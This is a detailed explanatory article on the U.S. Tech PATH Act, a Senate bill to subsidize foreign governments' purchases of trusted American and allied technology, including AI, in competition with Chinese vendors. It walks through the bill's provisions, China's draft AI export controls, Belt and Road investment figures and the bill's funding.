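# The U.S. Tech PATH Act: a Senate bill to counter Chinese AI sales abroad

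## Chinese AI sales abroad and the bill written to counter them

The U.S. Tech PATH Act (S. 4570), whose name is short for Technology Procurement and Access to Trusted Hardware, is a Senate bill that would have the State Department help foreign governments buy American and other trusted technology, including artificial intelligence. Trusted technology is, roughly, technology free of control by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Senators Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the bill on May 19, 2026. Alper (2026) broke the story for Reuters in *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad* and described the bill's aim as countering Chinese sales of AI tools overseas. The bill would set up a program to advise and subsidize foreign buyers and would authorize $500 million for it through 2031. Shaheen said that competition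 with China centers on America's ability "to develop and promote technologies of the future to our partners", and that the United States "can offer a better deal". Ricketts called American technology "proven, reliable, and secure", unlike China's, and said the bill would reduce vulnerabilities to foreign adversaries.

In *Ranking Member Shaheen, Senator Ricketts Introduce Bipartisan Legislation*, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's press release for the bill, the sponsors point out that foreign partners have long had programs through which to buy American arms. They want a similar program for digital technology that combines guidance, financing, and long-term training and maintenance. On this view, American suppliers lose sales less because of their products than because Washington gives foreign governments too little help in buying them. Whether that is right depends a good deal on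 what Chinese companies sell and why governments choose it.

The bill is a form of export promotion, or government help for selling goods abroad, such as loans, grants or advice to buyers. Washington's better-known tool against Chinese AI is the export control, a rule that bans some sales abroad or requires a license for them. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), American controls on advanced chips have so far helped keep the US developers Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, though Chinese rivals are finding workarounds. But chip controls can at most leave a Chinese vendor with fewer chips to sell, which does little for a ministry in a third country that has a Chinese offer and no American one.

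The bill would authorize $500 million, which means it would permit spending up to that amount but provide no money. The State Department could spend any of it only if Congress also passed an appropriation, a law that provides the money. Alper wrote of a new $500 million fund, but according to the committee's release, the authorization is for an existing State Department aid fund, the Cyberspace, Digital Connectivity, and Related Technologies Fund.

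### What Chinese companies sell, layer by layer

Ricketts said the bill would promote exports of the full American "AI tech stack". The stack is everything an AI service needs: chips, data centers and cloud, models, security and applications. Chinese companies supply foreign customers at most of these levels, though not always through sales in the usual sense.

A government ministry can use a Chinese open-weight model without signing a contract with the company that made it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax have all released such models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on China's open-weight models, describes them as free to deploy and customize and as spreading around the world. It lists openness, along with performance on the task at hand, among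 the things developers weigh most. A ministry that runs such a model itself pays for computers, electricity and engineers, and it can keep its documents on its own machines.

No subsidy under the bill can undercut a model that is free to download. An American program could instead make the other costs cheaper (hosting, adaptation to a local language and staff training), offer a better model, or persuade a ministry that the free one carries risks. Free downloads also make the trade hard to measure. Analysts usually count downloads, but one agency may download a model once and use it to serve a million citizens, while an automated testing system downloads the same files every night. Trade statistics miss these downloads because they don't pass through customs or generate invoices.

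Many customers use a model without downloading its parameters. They use a website or an app, or their own software sends requests to the company's servers through an application programming interface (API), usually for a fee that rises with the amount of text. AsiaOne reports that Chinese models have gained ground abroad since DeepSeek's R1 model appeared in early 2025, helped by lower prices and improving capabilities. Paid access brings in revenue, but the vendors hold the records. Outsiders have to estimate it from web traffic or from marketplaces that resell access to many models, and each of these sources covers only some of the customers. Unlike customers who download a model, those who pay for access also send the text of every request to someone else's servers.

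A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area from which a cloud company serves nearby customers. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent all run regions outside China. A local region appeals to governments because their data can stay in the country while someone else runs the machines. Nedopil (2026), in *China Belt and Road Initiative (BRI) Investment Report 2025*, tracks Chinese deals in the countries that have joined China's overseas infrastructure program, and found a record $28.7 billion in technology and manufacturing in 2025. That total includes data centers, but also battery and solar factories. Nedopil also cites data showing that cross-border investment worldwide in large data center and semiconductor projects came to nearly $300 billion in the first half of 2025.

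Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI processors, the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, and sells them inside servers and as complete clusters. Unit shipments would be the natural measure of this business. Foreign customers presumably compete with Chinese buyers for these processors, because American controls keep Nvidia's best chips from Chinese developers and push those developers toward Huawei.

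Telecom equipment is the oldest of these businesses, and only partly an AI business. Huawei and ZTE sell the base stations, switches and software that make up a mobile network. An operator that installs one company's equipment usually buys its upgrades and spare parts for years, so the first contract leads to many later sales. AI services reach most users over such networks, which is one reason for a bill about AI to cover telecom equipment. Alper lists telecom equipment among the things the bill would help foreign governments buy, along with AI models, chips, cloud systems, cybersecurity products and biotechnology.

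Chinese companies also sell surveillance and "smart city" systems, which include cameras, software that recognizes faces and license plates, and control rooms where police or traffic managers watch the results. The customer is a government, which buys the AI as part of a public works contract. A city that buys such a system may not think of itself as choosing an AI supplier. Contract values exist for individual projects, but they combine the software with poles, cables and screens, so nobody can work out the AI share from the total.

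These layers are measured in different units, such as downloads, paid requests, data center investment, chip shipments and city contracts, so they cannot be combined into one total. A company can also be strong in one layer and absent from another. Claims that China is "winning" or "losing" AI markets abroad should therefore specify the layer.

### Price, credit and help from Beijing

Price has the clearest support as a reason for buying Chinese AI. AsiaOne puts it first, and ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes developers around the world turning to Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones. But both sources discuss models, and mostly developers and companies. A finance ministry paying for a data center has a different problem because it needs the money up front.

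Chinese suppliers can often help with financing. Under the Belt and Road Initiative, according to Nedopil, a Chinese bank or the Chinese contractor itself typically lends the money for a construction project. Institutions of the host government sometimes guarantee the loan, and oil or gas may back the guarantee. This lets the contractor win orders from buyers who have not yet raised the cash.

It is less clear how far this applies to AI. Nedopil notes that many of the large projects are resource-backed and earn revenue, which lowers the risk for the Chinese parties. A ministry's chatbot or a network of street cameras doesn't produce anything that can repay a loan, as a gas plant does, so a lender would have to rely on the government's general credit or on other collateral, and might not offer the same terms. Telecom networks fall in between, since subscribers pay bills.

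The sponsors' proposal is indirect evidence that buyers want training and faster delivery. The two senators want the State Department to streamline procurement, station technology experts at embassies, and offer long-term maintenance and training. This suggests they believe American offers now come slowly and with too little support afterwards. Demand for training would make sense, because a government with few engineers of its own gets little from a free model until somebody shows its staff how to run it.

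Beijing's support goes beyond credit. The Chinese commerce ministry said on October 16, 2026, that China supports countries of the Global South in building up their AI capacity. Its answers to reporters, which the financial news site 金融界 (JRJ) reprinted in full as *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), also include a promise of extra help with technology exports among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China proposed in 2025. Membership in a Chinese-led organization would therefore bring easier access to Chinese technology. The ministry made this promise even as it announced new export controls.

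### The October 2026 draft controls

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it limits. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), some technologies may not leave China under any circumstances, while a much longer list may leave subject to restrictions. Other laws set out the review process. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 are in AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Public comment ran until November 15.

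Of the 40 additions, 14 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The ban would cover AI that generates and mutates malicious code, while AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would be restricted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defense and core government affairs. AsiaOne links the proposal to worry in Beijing that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help cyberattackers. It also cites a July Reuters report that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

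China's restrictions on AI exports do little to help American vendors because they exempt most of the ways foreigners use Chinese AI. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, and most foreign use clearly involves no such transfer.

| How the AI reaches a foreign customer | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software subscription | Outside the controls, even when the model is a restricted one |
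| Lightweight version running on a local device | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| New open release of restricted technology | Simplified, near-automatic license |
| Restricted model in the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | License, with the simplified procedure available |
| Restricted model deployed locally abroad in other settings | License |
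| Prohibited technology | No export |

The ministry also said that the draft does not cover products made with the listed technologies. A finished server or camera, for example, would be outside its scope. The solar entries are an exception because they include some key equipment. Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centers abroad would also get the near-automatic license, as would those that send chip designs to foreign factories.

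According to two rows of the table, a company that wants to publish a restricted model needs a license, which Beijing intends to grant almost as soon as the company files for it. Once the model is public, the technology has entered the public domain and is no longer subject to the controls. If the rules take effect in this form, open release will remain the easiest way to get technology out of China unless it is on the prohibited list. The license requirement would also give the ministry a chance to refuse.

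The draft would affect only one kind of customer, a government that wants to run a restricted Chinese model on its own servers. That government would depend on a Chinese license, much as a buyer of advanced American chips may depend on an American one. An American seller could use this as a selling point, but a weak one, because Washington has its own record of export controls. The government could also avoid needing a license by using an open-weight model that is already public.

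A temporary rule took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue comes into force. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. They must also register if control of the technology's owner passes to a foreign entity. ChinaTechNews.com reported on October 24 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, citing a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The article calls this an approval, but the ministry's announcement mentions only registration, and both companies' models were in use abroad long before. Exporters must list the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value on the registration form, so Beijing is collecting country-by-country figures on licensed AI technology that would be useful to an American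 program.

### What the $213 billion counts

Alper compared the bill's $500 million with the record $213 billion that China "poured" into the Belt and Road Initiative in 2025. Xi Jinping unveiled the infrastructure program in 2013. The $213 billion figure comes from a careful count in Nedopil's report, but it does not measure spending on AI.

Nedopil counts about 350 deals in 150 countries that have signed a cooperation agreement with China, worth $128.4 billion in construction contracts and $85.2 billion in investments. "Poured" suits the investments but not the contracts, because the customer owes the Chinese company for the construction work, even if a Chinese bank lends the money. More than half of the total is therefore orders won by Chinese builders. China's commerce ministry, which counts differently, reported $35.7 billion in investment and $201.7 billion in new contracts for the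 first eleven months of the year. The two totals are similar, but the split between investment and contracts is very different, and Nedopil complains that the ministry's definitions are not transparent.

Energy accounted for 43 percent of the total, most of it for oil and gas, and metals and mining for another 15 percent. Two projects make up a fifth of the total: a gas industrial park in Nigeria, at about $20 billion, and an oil and gas agreement in the Republic of Congo, at $23 billion.

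The report has no separate figure for AI. The closest category is technology and manufacturing, at $28.7 billion, which includes semiconductors and data centers but also a lithium battery factory in Portugal and a solar glass plant in Egypt. That amount is 13 percent of the total, but elsewhere in the report Nedopil puts the technology sector's share at 9 percent, or about $19 billion. The smaller figure may leave out general manufacturing.

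The count also misses most of what this section describes. It aims to cover only construction and investment deals of roughly $20 million or more in countries that have joined the initiative, so it excludes free downloads, model subscriptions and ordinary server sales. Nedopil notes that TikTok, whose owner ByteDance is one of China's main AI developers, put more than $37 billion into a data center in Brazil. That project is larger than the entire technology and manufacturing line, but the $213 billion total excludes it because Brazil never joined the initiative.

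## What the Tech PATH Act would do

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported the *U.S. Technology Procurement and Access to Trusted Hardware Act* (2026) to the full Senate on July 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Senate record. The committee struck out the entire text that Shaheen and Ricketts had introduced and replaced it. The latest printing contains both versions, with the replacement in italics after the struck text, which fills about half of the 49 pages. A search for a phrase is therefore likely to find it twice, sometimes with different words around it. This section describes the replacement, which is the text the committee wants the Senate to pass.

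The bill would create the United States Cyber and Digital Technology Procurement Program within the State Department's Bureau for Cyberspace and Digital Policy. To see how it would work, suppose the health ministry of a middle-income country wants to move its patient records to a commercial cloud and license an AI model that summarizes them for doctors. The country has no alliance with the United States, its mobile network runs on Huawei equipment, and a Chinese company has already made the ministry an offer.

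### The request

The bill calls the buyer a "foreign government partner" and specifies only that the term includes international organizations. It doesn't list eligible countries, set an income ceiling or require a treaty, so a health ministry or a regional development bank could take part. Buyers would not have to be U.S. allies, although Reuters reported that the bill would subsidize purchases by "allied governments", and MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that "U.S. allies" could buy American products more easily.

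The bill asks for a "demand-driven mechanism" that responds to needs the foreign government has identified itself, but it doesn't describe an application or set a deadline for answering one. The ministry would presumably start at the American embassy. The natural contact is a Regional Technology Officer, a diplomat who handles technology issues across several countries. Under the U.S. Code's *Regional Technology Officer Program*, these officers promote American leadership in technology and work with partners to deploy new technology in support of democratic values. The bill would also have them help embassies find governments to join the Program. Commercial officers, who help American companies sell abroad, could do the same.

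A foreign capital may not have a U.S. technology officer. The 2022 law that created the officers called for at least two in each of the State Department's regional bureaus, and a single bureau can cover dozens of countries. The bill would have every embassy in a participating country host at least one full-time person who knows cybersecurity and technology, but only "to the maximum extent possible". It would also extend the authorization for the technology officers, up to $25 million a year, from 2027 to 2032, and have the department study whether to give Foreign Service officers a career track in technology policy.

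Washington could also approach the health ministry first. One of the Program's purposes is to assess the risks of foreign governments adopting technology from China and the other countries of concern, and to use that assessment to choose which governments to approach. The Chinese offer would therefore probably make the ministry a higher priority. A government that understood this would have a reason to get a Chinese quotation before contacting the U.S. embassy.

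### What the ministry could buy

The Secretary of State would have to give priority to five categories of technology.

| Category | What the bill lists |
|---|---|
| Software, with subscriptions and licenses | Operating systems; enterprise management software; cloud storage and access to computing power; industrial control and automation software; simulation and modeling software, including digital twins; platforms for managing robots and other industrial devices |
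| Hardware | Processors; operator consoles and other human-machine interfaces; switches, routers and other networking equipment; industrial networking equipment; biotechnology equipment, including genomic sequencers; "other related technologies" |
| Cybersecurity | Firewalls; intrusion detection and prevention; systems that collect and analyze security alerts; threat intelligence and monitoring; endpoint detection; security operations centers; secure authentication; training and consulting |
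| Telecommunications | Subsea fiber-optic cable and associated equipment; cellular equipment, including open radio access networks; satellite-enabling infrastructure; broadband infrastructure |
| Products that enable the adoption of AI | Compute; storage; memory; models, both closed- and open-weight; AI model licenses; edge AI capabilities, including next-generation smartphone technology and mobile operating systems; AI model applications |

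The ministry's order would fall into two of these categories, with cloud computing under software and the model license under AI. The license is listed separately from the model, which fits how companies sell closed-weight models, where the developer keeps the parameters private and sells customers the right to use the model. If the ministry preferred an American open-weight model, the Program could still help pay for the computing power, the storage and the application that doctors would see.

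Edge AI is AI that runs on a device near the user, such as a phone in a rural clinic with a poor connection. Because the list includes edge AI and mobile operating systems, the Program extends well beyond data centers. Each list also begins with "including", so the lists are open-ended.

Each year the Secretary of State would decide whether to add technologies to the list or remove them, based on the national security risk to the United States if a foreign country of concern gained a significant share of a partner country's market for the technology. Buyers' needs are not part of this test, which fits poorly with a demand-driven program. For example, a product that many health ministries wanted but no Chinese company sold would have a weak case for inclusion.

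### What "trusted" means

The bill limits the priority list to trusted technology. The Secretary of State, in coordination with the Secretary of Commerce, would have to find that no foreign country of concern owns, controls or influences a product's provider, supplier or manufacturer, and that the product poses no unacceptable risk to U.S. national security or to the "security and safety of United States persons".

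The list of countries comes from a section of the U.S. Code on defense purchases of magnets and tungsten, which defines a "covered nation" as North Korea, China, Russia or Iran. The wording about American security and safety closely matches a Commerce Department rule, the eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries*, which names those four countries as well as Cuba and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The bill's idea of trust thus resembles the one in existing rules against foreign adversaries, which focus on who is behind a product.

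Neither finding requires American origin. Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland or the French AI developer Mistral could qualify, although the bill's formal title mentions only "United States-origin" technologies. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee release refers to "American and allied" technology, which is closer to the text. The bill also calls for clear guidelines on how trusted foreign suppliers can enter the Program. But the Program's purposes include building long-term purchasing pipelines only "with United States providers", not with allied companies.

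The word "influence" could exclude some American products too. The bill sets no threshold for it, so the Secretary would have to decide whether an American company qualifies if it has a large Chinese investor or most of its factories in China. An American company could download a Chinese open-weight model, train it further on medical text and sell the result under its own name. Alibaba or DeepSeek would arguably still be the manufacturer, and the bill doesn't specify whether the seller or the manufacturer counts. The department could also refuse such a model under the finding on security risk.

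The bill does not require anyone to test a model before calling it "trusted", though a health official who hears the word may assume that somebody has. It sets no standard for how often the model may invent a drug allergy, how well it handles the local language, or how easily someone can get it to reveal a patient's record. The definition mentions only the safety of United States persons, which most of the ministry's patients are not. A Chinese model would fail the first condition however well it did in medical tests, while an American one could meet both conditions even if it did badly in every test.

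The State Department could arrange tests anyway. The bill mentions technical evaluations among the matters on which the department should work with other agencies, and purchases must be consistent with suitable cybersecurity standards. Under these provisions, officials would decide whether anyone checks a model's behavior. The bill also has no rule on how long a finding of trust lasts. Developers replace their models every few months, so the department would need to decide whether to trust a trusted model's successor.

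### The diversion-risk assessment

Before approving a partnership, the Secretary of State would have to assess the risk that the technology could be misused or diverted to someone other than the approved buyer. The assessment would have to cover how well the foreign government enforces export controls, whether it has passed technology to foreign countries of concern in the past, and what those countries have invested in its critical sectors. The State Department would also have to consult the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon.

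Much of this has little to do with a health ministry, which doesn't police exports. But under the bill, the foreign government is the partner and the ministry is one of its agencies, so the ministry's request would depend partly on the customs service. The question about past transfers is the most relevant to a cloud purchase because it includes "permitting remote access to technology", and a user in China can log in to computers in another country without a chip crossing a border.

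It is less clear whether the Huawei network would count as an investment in a critical sector, because the country's operators bought the equipment with their own money. A Chinese-owned port or power company clearly would count, but the network could matter more to the security of patient records.

The department would send the assessment to four committees: Foreign Relations and Commerce in the Senate, and Foreign Affairs and Energy and Commerce in the House. It would update the assessment every year while the partnership lasted. The committees could object or hold a hearing, but the bill gives them no vote. The bill also sets no level of risk at which the department must refuse a partnership. The department must impose monitoring and mitigation requirements in proportion to the risk, so a finding of high risk could just lead to a stricter agreement. That gives officials room to work with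 countries where Chinese companies are already strong, which are the countries the bill is mainly meant to reach.

### Human rights vetting and the barred recipients

The bill bars the Program from funding a foreign country of concern, or any country, entity or person under Treasury sanctions. Some Treasury sanctions cut off most dealings with a whole country, while others name a few dozen people in it. The bill doesn't specify whether the second kind makes a country one "upon which sanctions are imposed", so it is unclear whether a ministry there could receive funding.

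The bill also bars funds for anyone on the Entity List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. The list names people and organizations that BIS believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against U.S. security or foreign policy interests. Exporters need a license to send them the goods specified in their entries.

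The bill cites the wrong title of the Code of Federal Regulations, the collection of federal agencies' rules, for the Entity List. It places the list in part 744 of title 14, which covers aeronautics and space. In the online edition, the eCFR's *Title 14*, that part number is reserved and has nothing in it. The list is in part 744 of title 15, according to BIS's *Where can I find the Entity List*. The mistake was in the introduced bill, and the committee carried it over into the replacement. It probably wouldn't matter in practice, since the bill also identifies the list by its name and by the agency that keeps it.

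The text has other errors like this. Private partners are to advance the "objections" of the Program, which must mean "objectives", and the Development Finance Corporation, a federal lender, appears as a "Cooperation". The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the bill on June 17 in a batch of 22, and the transcript in its *Business Meeting* (2026) contains no discussion of the bill's wording.

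Governments that clear these bars would still go through human rights vetting, which section 4(i) divides into two inquiries. One looks for credible information that the government has committed serious human rights abuses or engaged in corruption. The other looks for credible information that it uses, or is likely to use, technology supported under the bill for any of the following:

- violations of human rights
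- targeted or mass surveillance that violates the rule of law or fundamental freedoms
- monitoring of journalists, activists, human rights defenders, opposition parties or dissidents
- internet shutdowns, or limits on elections or protests
- political censorship and the suppression of opponents
- denial of technology or services on discriminatory grounds such as race or religion
- repression of people beyond the country's borders

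Only the inquiry into misuse of the technology can disqualify a government. Section 4(i)(3) makes a government ineligible if the Secretary of State determines that it engages in the activities listed above. The bill has no such rule for past abuses or corruption, so the department could approve the health ministry's request even if the vetting found that senior officials had taken bribes on the ministry's last three computer contracts.

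Other laws narrow this gap somewhat. If the Treasury had sanctioned the officials for corruption, the Program could not fund them. Section 620M of the Foreign Assistance Act, known as the Leahy law, bars aid to units of foreign security forces when credible information ties them to gross violations of human rights. But the Leahy law does not cover a health ministry, and sanctions apply only to people the Treasury has named.

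The disqualification rule's second weakness is timing. The vetting covers technology that a government "is likely to use" for repression, but the rule applies to governments that "engage in" repression. Read literally, the rule might not cover a first-time buyer, which has not yet received anything from the Program. The department could expect the ministry's new system to help the police find wounded protesters through their hospital records and still have no duty to refuse. On a broader reading, the "activities" are the abuses on the list, whatever equipment the government uses for them, so a government that already tracks journalists with Chinese cameras would be ineligible from the start. The Secretary of State would choose between these readings, and could turn down a government with a bad record as a matter of policy, but the bill doesn't require it.

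### Approval and the choice of supplier

The Director of the office that runs the Program would make the decision on the ministry's country, in coordination with other officials. The Secretary of State could either set up a new Office of United States Technology Procurement or assign the work to an existing office in the bureau, so the bill might not create a new office, although Alper reported that it would. Either way, the office would have a director, a deputy and staff with experience in managing grants, evaluating programs, and selling, deploying or buying technology.

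The Director approves partnerships with governments, but the bill doesn't require the Director to approve each purchase. It also doesn't specify who picks the cloud company or the AI developer, and it has no rules for a tender. Presumably the ministry would follow its own country's purchasing law, with American advice. That advice may come partly from industry, since the bill calls for help from "United States industry technical experts, as appropriate". The same experts could help decide which technologies to prioritize for the country. The bill has no conflict-of-interest rule for these experts, although people who understand cloud systems well often work for companies that sell them.

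The bill has a section meant to preserve competition. The State Department may not unduly interfere with competition among American providers or try to replace it. It may not condition its support on commercial terms that an American provider would not voluntarily accept in an ordinary deal. It also may not require foreign governments to get American approval for purchases from American companies outside the Program, unless another law requires it. The health ministry could therefore skip the process and sign directly with an American cloud company.

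These clauses protect sellers more than buyers. If the ministry found the price too high, the department couldn't require a discount in exchange for supporting the deal. A developer might use the same clause to resist demands for independent tests of its model, though it's unclear whether a test counts as a commercial term. The protection covers only American providers, so an allied supplier that lost a contract because of the department's advice would have no claim under it. Small American companies that lack contacts abroad may receive extra help, as long as it doesn't give them an unfair advantage over other American providers.

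### Paying for the order

The Program would fund the buyer through "assistance or financing". The bill sets no maximum subsidy and no fixed share for the ministry to pay. It directs the Secretary of State to seek cost-sharing as far as practicable, on the theory that a government which has spent its own money will keep buying. For instance, the Program might pay for moving the records to the cloud while the ministry pays for the cloud service.

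Monthly fees for cloud contracts and model licenses are the bigger problem for a ministry, because a subsidy only postpones the full price. The bill addresses this with a "sustainability assessment", a study of whether the foreign government can afford to keep the technology, and with help writing a long-term budget. The bill would not oblige the department to stop if the study found that the ministry couldn't pay after the subsidy ended.

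For larger projects, the bill provides for blended finance, which combines public money with private investment to reduce the risk to investors. This suits a data center, which can earn revenue from several customers, better than a license for one ministry. The department would also work case by case with the Commerce Department, the Development Finance Corporation and the U.S. Trade and Development Agency on financing and other matters.

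The $500 million would go to the Cyberspace, Digital Connectivity, and Related Technologies Fund (CDT Fund), which Congress created in December 2023. The law that created the fund already allows much of what the bill describes. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of State may use the CDT Fund to help foreign governments and international institutions adopt secure communications technology, including through "efforts to grow global markets" for secure products. The Secretary may also add other purposes, and must justify the spending in detail every year. The State Department could probably pay for part of the health ministry's order under existing law, if it had the money and wanted to. The bill would add a dedicated program, a list of priorities and a set of checks.

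Police and armed forces could receive Program money only if they own and operate the country's civilian critical infrastructure. An army that runs the national airport might qualify, while an ordinary police force would not. But the rule would not limit that army to buying things for the airport, and it may not cover a civilian intelligence service, which is arguably neither police nor military. In both cases, preventing abuse would depend on the human rights vetting, which has the weaknesses described above.

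The Secretary of State would have to notify four congressional committees at least 15 days before obligating money from the CDT Fund, that is, before making a legally binding promise to spend it. The four are the Senate and House Appropriations Committees, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The department wouldn't need their consent, but they would have time to object before the money was obligated.

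The bill lists "ease and speed of acquisition" among the reasons governments buy from China. Yet it sets no deadlines for the assessment, the vetting or the findings of trust. The only fixed period between the ministry's request and the money is the 15-day notice, which makes the ministry wait. A Chinese vendor faces none of these steps. The Program could still save the ministry time, for example by explaining American export rules or reusing the department's findings of trust for earlier buyers, but that would depend on how many people handled requests and how quickly.

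### Delivery, training and end-use monitoring

The Program is supposed to keep supporting the ministry after the contract. It would help plan the purchase and installation, study whether the ministry has enough skilled people, and train its staff to choose, configure and integrate the new systems. This part of the bill responds most directly to what Chinese suppliers offer, since the bill counts training and maintenance among their attractions. The stated aim of the training is to "ensure a long-term arrangement with United States suppliers". Training staff only to run one American company's cloud would serve that aim, but it might leave the ministry less able to bargain over the contract's renewal.

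The bill doesn't require the ministry to remove Chinese equipment or to refuse it in the future. Its doctors could reach the American cloud over the Huawei network, and the ministry could buy Chinese computers for its clinics the following year. The State Department might ask for some separation between the systems as one of its risk requirements, but that would be negotiable. The Program works by making the American offer more attractive, and a government can accept it without choosing between the United States and China.

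Every agreement under the Program must provide for end-use monitoring, which means checking after a sale that the buyer is using the goods as agreed and has not passed them on. The bill lets the State Department decide what these checks involve. Inspectors can count routers in a server room, but to check a cloud service they would need records of who logged in, from where, and how much computing power they used. The cloud company has such records, but a buyer such as a health ministry may not want a foreign government inspecting a system that holds its citizens' medical files. The bill warns that foreign governments may compel access to data held by Chinese-aligned suppliers, so the department would have to convince the ministry that its own checks were different from that kind of access.

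The bill applies the same monitoring requirement to closed-weight and open-weight models, although open-weight models are harder to monitor. The developer of a closed-weight model that runs on its own servers can see unusual use and cut off a customer. Once a ministry has copied an open-weight model's parameters to its own machines, neither the developer nor the State Department can see how it uses them, and the ministry can pass on a copy in minutes. The bill also doesn't specify what happens when monitoring finds abuse. The foreign government might become ineligible for further support, but no clause requires the vendor to end the service.

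### Reports, audits and the end of the Program

Within a year of the bill becoming law and annually after that, the State Department would report to the same four committees that receive the diversion-risk assessments. The report would list every participating government and how much each had bought or invested since it joined. For the health ministry's purchases, it would name the cloud company and the AI developer, give the total value, describe the technology and explain how it met the original request, if there was one. It would also set out next steps, any difficulties and how the department was addressing the risk of technology transfer.

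Such a list would make it fairly easy to see whether a few large companies were getting most of the business. But the bill doesn't require the department to publish the report, so the public might see only what the committees released. The report also doesn't specifically have to cover the results of human rights vetting, or whether the AI model worked well enough for doctors to keep using it, though the department could include both under "progress and results".

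The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would review the Program within the first year and then at least every two years. It would examine whether the department had enough staff and money, whether it had set up working procedures, how well it evaluated results, and which technologies it had added or removed. It could also look into other questions, including the vetting. The first review would come too early to reveal much about purchases, since a new office might still be hiring, but it could show whether the department had written the rules that the bill leaves open.

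The Program would end eight years after the bill became law. The bill authorizes $500 million only through fiscal year 2031, so a Program that began in early 2027 would run for more than three years after the authorization ended unless Congress renewed the funding. One of the Program's stated purposes is to set up purchasing pipelines that continue after it ends. The health ministry could still be renewing its cloud contract and model license in 2036. By then the State Department's authority under the Program would have expired, and the bill does not assign the monitoring to anyone else.

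## The money and the bill's progress in Congress

The bill authorizes $500 million for the Program "for fiscal year 2026 through fiscal year 2031" but does not appropriate any money. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the sum is yearly or a total, but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's release says it is "over" the period, so it is a total.

The $500 million averages about $83 million a year over six years. But fiscal 2026 ended on September 30. If the first money came in fiscal 2027, the average would be $100 million a year over five years, and if it came in fiscal 2028, $125 million over four. The bill doesn't divide the total by year, so a late start wouldn't reduce it. Congress could also provide much less than the full amount, or nothing.

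If twenty governments took part, $100 million a year would come to $5 million each. That might pay for moving a ministry's records to the cloud, but not for a large data center. The Program's budget would still be large compared with those of similar agencies. The U.S. Trade and Development Agency, which funds feasibility studies and other early work on foreign projects that may buy American goods, received $87 million in fiscal 2026.

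The bill would separately authorize $2 million for the office that runs the Program, covering fiscal years 2026 through 2028. Fiscal 2026 is already over, which leaves about $1 million for each of the other two years, enough for a handful of staff. The Program would run for several years after 2028, but the State Department would have to pay the staff from its general budget.

### The fund that would receive the money

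Congress created the CDT Fund to help other countries with cybersecurity and internet access. The U.S. Code's *Authorization of appropriations* allows it $150 million over the five years from October 1, 2023. S. 4570 would authorize the $500 million for the Program in addition to that amount. If Congress provided both sums in full, more than three quarters of the fund's money would go to helping foreign governments buy technology.

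The fund's first appropriation was $50 million for fiscal 2024, a third of the five-year total. Nathaniel Fick, then the U.S. ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, described the plans for it in The Record's *America's cyber ambassador on how to spend $50 million in foreign aid*. Fick wanted to pay for a few projects and do them well. Candidates included branch lines from new undersea cables to Pacific islands and help in making Western 5G equipment competitive on price with Chinese equipment. He also wanted to keep some money back for governments hit by cyberattacks.

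Plans like these use up $50 million quickly. Fick said that requests from foreign governments had been piling up for years and that demand would exceed supply.

The money the fund has received since then is harder to trace. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026) lists the accounts in the foreign affairs budget for fiscal years 2025 through 2027, and the CDT Fund is not among them. Congress may have set money aside for the fund within a larger account, in which case the tables would not show the amount.

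### Section 11 and what would have to give way

The committee's replacement text added section 11, which requires the money for carrying out the act to be "derived from amounts authorized to be appropriated or otherwise made available" to the State Department. Shaheen and Ricketts proposed this requirement in their draft replacement, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*.

Section 11 could mean that the Program must be funded from the State Department's existing budget, or it could rule out only money from other agencies. The second reading is possible because the CDT Fund belongs to the department. The $500 million is therefore arguably an amount authorized for the department, in which case a new appropriation to the fund would satisfy the section. Bills meant to add no cost often state that they authorize no additional funds, and S. 4570 has no such sentence. The sponsors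 may have wanted to reassure colleagues wary of new foreign aid without giving up the $500 million.

The difference may matter less in practice, because appropriators work within a total for foreign affairs. Unless they raise that total, money for the Program has to come from other foreign affairs spending. The proposals for fiscal 2027 are far apart, according to figures from the Congressional Research Service.

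| | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, president's request | Fiscal 2027, House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department and related programs, after cancellations of earlier funding | $50.07 billion | $35.51 billion | $47.37 billion |
| Main account for economic and development aid | $6.77 billion | $5.00 billion | $6.89 billion |
| State Department salaries and other personnel costs | $3.99 billion | $3.71 billion | $4.00 billion |
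| Trade and Development Agency | $87 million | $77 million | $87 million |

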